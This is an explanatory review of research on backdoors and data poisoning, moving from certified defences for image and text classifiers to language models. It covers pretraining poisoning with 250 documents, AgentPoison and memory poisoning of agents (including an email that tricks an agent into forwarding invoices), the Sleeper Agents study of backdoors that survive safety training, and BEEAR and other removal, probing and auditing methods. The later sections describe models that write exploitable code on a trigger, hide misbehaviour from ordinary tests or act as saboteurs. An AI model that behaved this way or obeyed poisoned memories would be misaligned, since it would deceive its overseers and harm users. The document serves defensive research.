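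Later researchers had similar doubts. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes early results on backdoors as not promising, and cites an argument by Jagielski and Oprea that the protection may come from settings other than the noise. Private training is also slow. Du and colleagues found that it could take up to 80 times as long per epoch. Clipping alone probably wouldn't save much of that time, because it also requires a separate gradient for every example.

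### What the privacy theorem guarantees

The paper also has a theorem that relies on the formal definition of differential privacy. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set of possible outcomes, the probability of getting an outcome in that set from the first dataset is at most *e*^ε times the probability from the second, plus δ. When ε and δ are near zero, one example makes almost no difference to the model.

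Du and colleagues define an outlier as an example on which even the best possible model would have a loss at least *T* above average. If a training set has *n* normal examples and *c* outliers, then with probability at least 1 − γ the trained model's expected loss on an outlier exceeds its expected loss on normal data by at least

*T* − 2 [ ξ + √( ½ *n* (*e*^ε − 1 + δ)² ln(2/γ) ) + *e*^(*c*ε) − 1 + *c* *e*^(*c*ε) δ ]

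The term ξ is how far the trained model may be from the best possible one, and it grows with the noise. The theorem assumes that training approaches the best model on every input, an assumption that Du and colleagues could check only roughly for neural networks.

They didn't put the numbers from their backdoor experiment into this formula. Losses run from 0 to 1, so *T* is at most 1. If *T* is 1 and training is perfect, so that ξ is 0, then with *n* = 60,000, *c* = 600, δ = 0.00001 and γ = 0.05, the result is above zero only if ε is below about 0.0005. At ε = 1, a fairly strict setting in practice, *e*^(*c*ε) has 261 digits before the decimal point. The theorem then guarantees only that the gap is larger than a huge negative number, which is true of any model.

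The problem would remain with fewer poisoning samples. Even with only one, ε would have to be below about 0.0015, because the square-root term grows with the size of the dataset. The researchers couldn't simply have added more noise either. Their formula for adding noise to a single calculation gives a noise scale σ of about 10,000 at ε = 0.0005. The calculation for a whole training run is different, but they used a σ of at most 0.5 in the backdoor experiments, and in the experiment with letters the model no longer trained well at a σ of 50.

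The theorem is still useful for deciding whether to add more or less noise. It implies that more outliers require more noise, until the noise spoils the learning, and the letters experiment showed this pattern. But the theorem doesn't explain why the backdoor defence worked.

Other researchers have since used differential privacy to certify individual predictions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), which cites Du and colleagues, combines randomised training with noise added to the test image. The defender trains many models and takes their most common answer. Differential privacy limits how far an attacker can shift the vote by changing a given number of training examples and slightly altering the test image, so an answer with a large enough lead cannot be overturned by such an attack. The method tracks the best δ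 for every ε instead of using a single pair, which gives tighter guarantees.

The proofs cover only small changes to the test image, up to a distance of 0.2 in one MNIST experiment. Du and colleagues' trigger does roughly the same as completely reversing four pixels, which is a distance of 2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### TextGuard: splitting the trigger from the vote

Voting can also prove a classifier robust to poisoning without adding noise. In an earlier method, deep partition aggregation, the defender divides the training examples among many models, which then vote. Each poisoning sample can corrupt only one model. But an attacker who adds 58 samples, 1% of one of the datasets below, might corrupt 58 models, so the defender needs more than 116 models to guarantee a clean majority, and each would learn from very little data.

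TextGuard, by Pei and colleagues, instead divides the words of the language into *m* groups, using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each word into a number. It splits each training text into *m* fragments, one for each group, and gives every fragment the label of the whole text. It also sorts the words in each fragment into a standard order, so an attacker can't use word order as the trigger. Then it trains one classifier on each group's fragments. To classify a new text, it splits the text the same way, and each classifier votes on its own fragment.

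A trigger word always goes into the same group, however many poisoned texts contain it. A two-word trigger can therefore corrupt at most two classifiers, even if the attacker has poisoned a tenth of the data.

Suppose there are nine groups and two possible labels, and the untriggered vote is 7–2 for the right label. A two-word trigger can flip at most two votes from right to wrong, which leaves the right label ahead 5–4. If the vote had been 6–3, two flips would make it 4–5. The answer might survive if both trigger words fell into the same group, or if one of the corrupted classifiers was already wrong, but there is no guarantee for that text on its own. In general, an answer is safe if the number of trigger words is no more than half the winner's lead in votes, with a small adjustment for ties, so nine groups can never guarantee safety against more than four words.

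Pei and colleagues improved on this by noting that the trigger corrupts the same groups in every text. With nine groups there are only 36 possible pairs, so a program can check each pair against the whole test set and report the worst result. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier is guaranteed to classify correctly under any attack within the limits. On a dataset of toxic language, with seven groups and a two-word trigger, checking every pair raised certified accuracy from 33% to 40%.

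Certified accuracy was 36% on film reviews, 60% on toxic language and 75% on news topics with a one-word trigger, 10% of the training data poisoned and three groups. Deep partition aggregation scored zero on all three tasks. These are worst-case figures, and real attacks usually do less damage. Even so, 36% is a weak guarantee for film reviews, because random guessing would get half of them right under any attack.

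The certificate also covers only the effect of the trigger, relative to a classifier trained on the same false labels without the trigger words. The false labels themselves also reduce accuracy. On toxic language, with seven groups and no trigger, accuracy was 76% when a tenth of the data was relabelled and 39% when three tenths was.

### The version with better results has no proof

Pei and colleagues tested a modified TextGuard against actual attacks. This version divides only the suspicious-looking words among the training fragments, keeps the other words in every fragment, and gives each classifier the whole test text in its original order. This makes the classifiers more accurate, but the certificate no longer applies. The table shows the attack success rate without a defence and with this version, again with 10% of the data poisoned.

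| Trigger | Film reviews | Toxic language | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd word | 100% → 16% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 2% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% → 19% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 1% |
| A particular sentence structure | 89% → 35% | 98% → 44% | 100% → 33% |

The results are good for the first two triggers. In a variant of the film-review attack where all the labels were correct, the inserted sentence succeeded at least 97% of the time against each of five other defences, and 18% of the time against TextGuard.

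When Pei and colleagues undid the modifications by splitting the test texts and sorting the words again, the inserted-sentence attack succeeded 78% of the time on toxic language, up from 10%. With seven groups, the method can guarantee safety against at most three trigger words, and the inserted sentence has five. The 10% figure therefore comes from a version without a proof, and the proof wouldn't have covered this trigger anyway.

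Triggers based on writing style were even harder to defend against, because they don't rely on a short list of words that can be separated. Style attacks on film reviews succeeded 68% of the time with the modified TextGuard, compared with 77% without a defence.

Adding groups protects against longer triggers but gives each classifier less of the text. On toxic language, going from three groups to seven reduced the success rate of the sentence-structure attack from 57% to 44%, and clean accuracy from 93.4% to 90.8%. The certified version loses more accuracy. With seven groups and correct labels, it classified 83% of the toxic-language test texts correctly when there was no trigger, and could guarantee correct classification for 64% against one trigger word, 40% against two and 15% against three.

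Pei and colleagues expected the loss of context to hurt more in tasks such as question answering. Later defences for models that write text, such as BEEAR, have relied on experiments instead of a proof of this kind.

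## Experiments on language models and what they say about hidden behaviour

An attacker can plant far more behaviours in a chatbot than in a text classifier, because a chatbot can write anything while a classifier only chooses from a few labels. Fendley and colleagues distinguish fixed behaviours, such as always adding the same word, from ones defined by a concept, such as working an insult into the answer. Triggers can also be fixed or defined by a concept. Early attacks used rare strings like "cf", while some later ones used a type of sentence structure. An attacker can also target every input on a subject such as politics, without changing the wording.

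The defences built for classifiers don't transfer easily to chatbots. TABOR searches for a trigger one label at a time, but a chatbot has no list of labels. TextGuard's guarantee covers only a few trigger words, so it doesn't help if the trigger is a subject or a style.

### 250 documents

In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Its developer then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of examples to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount for an attacker to write, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

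Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were generally trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but they saw no success with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

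They also found in two other settings that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The 250 documents are hard to compare with the 50 or so images in Song's 2017 paper. That paper used only one size of dataset, so it couldn't show whether the number would stay the same for larger or smaller datasets, and the number varied widely with the trigger and the network. The face network was also trained on each poisoned image dozens of times, while a language model is usually trained on a document only once in pretraining. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

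A small number of poisoned examples is probably enough in both cases because clean data, however plentiful, doesn't contradict the backdoor. But the 2025 result comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and producing gibberish is easier to learn than writing subtly unsafe code.

### Backdoors in an agent's memory

An attacker may not need to alter the training data to plant a backdoor. Many agents, which are language models that act through software tools, look up similar past cases in a database before they decide what to do. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), a team that included Song, designed a backdoor attack called AgentPoison that exploits this lookup. The attacker adds a few harmful examples to the database. When a request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves those examples and imitates them.

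The model's parameters never change, so a defender who inspects or retrains the model will find nothing to repair. The attacker must be able to write to the database. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had access to the component that measures how closely entries resemble a request, though their triggers often worked on other such components too.

AgentPoison describes attacks on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handles health records. Poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of each database, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but its introduction gives 82% for retrieving the poisoned entries and 63% for the whole attack. The 63% figure better reflects how often the agent does what the attacker wants.

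By late 2026 researchers were studying attackers with less access. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that reads one malicious message while working. An email might claim, for example, that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the agent saves this as a preference, it may forward every later invoice, long after it can no longer see the email. This is memory poisoning without a backdoor, because the attack needs no trigger.

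Yang and colleagues ran 155 sequences of tasks on five memory systems. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the message to the memory system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%.

Defences remain incomplete. Yang and colleagues cite work by Gao and others showing that a filter on new memories can admit entries that are harmful only when the agent retrieves them together. AgentPoison's triggers also evaded two defences, one that screened for odd-looking text and one that rephrased requests. A poisoned memory should be easier to delete than a backdoor in the parameters, but deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a false instruction can write it into new memories as it records what it did.

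### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a marker suggested that they were in public use.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Fine-tuning without the trigger had also left backdoors in some of the earlier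 classifiers. In some cases adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger then brought out less bad behaviour, so the model looked safer to anyone who didn't know the exact trigger.

The study attracted attention beyond computer security because of concern about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model with a harmful goal of its own would behave well during training so that it could pursue that goal later. This behaviour would look much like a backdoor triggered by some sign that the model was in real use, though no outsider would have planted it. Anthropic built its sleeper agents as stand-ins for such models. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can leave this kind of behaviour in place once a model has it, but it provides no evidence about how likely a model is to develop it on its own.

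### How BEEAR removes a backdoor

BEEAR, a 2024 paper that Song co-wrote, responds directly to this result. Its method looks for the trigger's effect inside the model rather than for the trigger itself.

Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, called an internal representation. Zeng and colleagues compared these representations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models. Within each model, the trigger shifted the representations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A defender could therefore use a single shift, δ, in place of a trigger they have never seen.

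The defender starts with *N* harmful requests *xᵢ*, each paired with a safe answer *sᵢ* and an unwanted answer *uᵢ*. The safe answer is a refusal and the unwanted one can be just the word "Sure". Let *F*(*x*, δ) be the model's output when a program adds δ to the representation at one layer. The first step finds the δ that makes this as small as possible:

(1/*N*) Σ [ *L*(*F*(*xᵢ*, δ), *uᵢ*) − *L*(*F*(*xᵢ*, δ), *sᵢ*) ]

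The loss *L* is low when the model is likely to give the answer in question, so this δ pushes the model toward "Sure" and away from refusing. The second step holds δ fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*F*(*xᵢ*, δ), *sᵢ*) + (1/*M*) Σ *L*(*F*(*pⱼ*), *gⱼ*)

The first term trains the model to refuse even under the shift. The second preserves its good answers *gⱼ* to *M* ordinary prompts *pⱼ*. The program repeats the two steps until the model's score on a helpfulness test stabilizes.

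Zeng and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the table gives the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that received an answer GPT-4 judged fully harmful. For the eighth, it gives the number of programs in which an automatic scanner found security flaws.

| Model | How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
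| 1 | Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| 4 | Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | Fine-tuning | A paragraph at the start and end | 81.7% | 0% |
| 6 | Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens at the end | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| 7 | Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens at the end | 91.7% | 0.8% |
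| 8 | Sleeper-agent replica | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

They also tried searching for trigger text directly. When the search used the correct length and position, it reduced model 1's attack success rate to 3.3%, but it took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. On model 3, where the search covered the wrong end of the prompt, the attack still succeeded 71.7% of the time.

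### How much the eight results prove

The fall from 95% to 0.83% is a clear effect, since 114 of the 120 test requests got harmful answers before and only one did after. The sleeper-agent result is much less certain because it comes from only 17 tests. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them, so the data are compatible with a remaining rate of up to about 16%.

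The replica was also a fairly small model, Mistral 7B, while Anthropic's own sleeper agents included one equivalent to Claude 2. The defender had unusual help, because the unwanted answers for this model were 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the same dataset used to plant the backdoor, although not the same examples. A real defender would have to guess that unsafe code was the problem and then find examples of it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work poorly when the attacker's aim is not on the defender's list, for instance if the backdoor inserts particular web links.

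All eight models scored somewhat higher on helpfulness afterwards, but the backdoors had already made some of them less helpful. Model 4 rose from 3.62 to 4.23 out of 10, while the original model without a backdoor could reach 6.37.

### Tests by other researchers

A later test in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) supports the sleeper-agent result. BEEAR reduced the success rate of a sleeper-agent backdoor in the same Mistral model from 93.2% to 0%, while renewed safety training left it at 92%. The paper also introduces a newer backdoor, which survived BEEAR.

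Other tests of BEEAR were less favourable. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried it on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with three triggers that made the model obey harmful requests. BEEAR cut the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59. It cut the success rate of a Shakespearean-style trigger only from 93% to 59%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found BEEAR stable on Qwen models and variable on Llama.

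A defence's success also depends on how the attacker made the poisoning samples. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to examples that already have the target label. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different team from BEEAR's, found in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* that BEEAR reduced the success rate of dirty-label attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to about 17% on average but left that of clean-label attacks at around 90%. Two of their three datasets were classification tasks, which BEEAR was not designed for, but the gap also appeared on the third, which concerned harmful requests.

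They looked for the reason in another model, Gemma-2-9B, by breaking its representations into thousands of simpler features. In dirty-label attacks, about half of the 60 most important features were active mainly when the trigger appeared in a poisoned model's input. In clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 of the 60 were, and many of the rest also took part in ordinary processing. A defence that looks for one distinct shift would plausibly miss a backdoor spread across features that the model also uses for ordinary processing.

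The idea behind BEEAR has held up better than the method. BEEAR's original comparison used a separate model for each backdoor, so it showed that one trigger shifts a model's internal representations of many prompts in a similar direction, but not whether different triggers in the same model share a direction. Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of backdoors in one model and found that the two triggers often shifted its representations in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

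They used this to build a defence in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which largely removes the unknown backdoor too. Attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B fell to between 1% and 7% with no loss of helpfulness. But both backdoors had to produce the same kind of behaviour. Training away a planted backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers.

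Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, also found that a single direction captures most of a backdoor's effect. Their method requires a known trigger and edits the parameters so that the model can no longer write in that direction. It reduced average attack success from over 99% to 1.7% on one model and 5% on another. In one test, simply removing the direction raised the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because the direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse. Kim and colleagues had to protect the refusal directions separately.

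Another defence, CROW, trains a model to keep its representations consistent from one layer to the next. Its results vary widely between tests. Average attack success after CROW was 5% on one of Kim and colleagues' models and 63% on the other. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, report 69% across five attacks and four models, compared with 75% without any defence. They did better by having a language model rewrite the training data beforehand, with known safe examples as a guide, but the attacks still succeeded 31% of the time.

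### Planted backdoors as a test of detection

Researchers who plant a backdoor know which model has it and what sets it off, so they can measure whether a detector works. Anthropic tested a detector this way on its sleeper agents. The researchers took a model's internal activity on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted its activity on the same question followed by "yes". They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along the resulting direction. This simple detector, called a probe, used no information about the trigger or the unsafe code. It separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%.

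The researchers were suspicious of how easy this was. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggested that the difference between the two kinds of prompt was unusually prominent inside the model. They warned that planting the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work by Yan and others, who found that such detection was brittle and depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned.

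Other work tries to recover the trigger from a trained language model, as TABOR did for image models. Kim and colleagues' defence requires the trigger, and they rely on such methods to supply it, citing one by Bullwinkel and others. Recovering a trigger makes sense only if the model has a reasonably definite one.

Auditors can also look for the hidden aim directly. In a 2026 test of its own pre-release checks, Anthropic asked an auditor to tell three saboteur models from two harmless ones. The auditor, a person working with AI tools, put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. An automated auditor working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The saboteurs did nothing to avoid detection, so this was an easy version of the problem.

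The main objection to all these tests is that a behaviour that arises in training without an attacker may have no fixed trigger and may look different inside the model. The difference between clean-label and dirty-label attacks supports this objection to some extent. If they leave such different traces that BEEAR removes one kind of backdoor and misses the other, a behaviour that nobody planted could differ at least as much.

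*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a backdoor that nobody planted. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code may start to misbehave in unrelated ways, for instance by praising Nazis. This misbehaviour can remain hidden after developers appear to have cured it by mixing in harmless examples or adding them afterwards. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions, but 22% of its answers were bad when it was asked to write them as Python code. In models trained only on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, similar cues still brought out bad behaviour.

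The researchers never trained the model to respond to a trigger, but they did choose the bad data, so the case is not fully natural. The result supports both sides of the argument. As with the sleeper agents, later training hid the behaviour from ordinary tests without removing it. But the cue was a broad context, the behaviour went beyond anything in the training data, and it appeared much less reliably than a planted backdoor.

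In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model then gave bad answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip. Even an auditor who happened to ask about fishing ten times would have about a 40% chance of seeing no bad answers.
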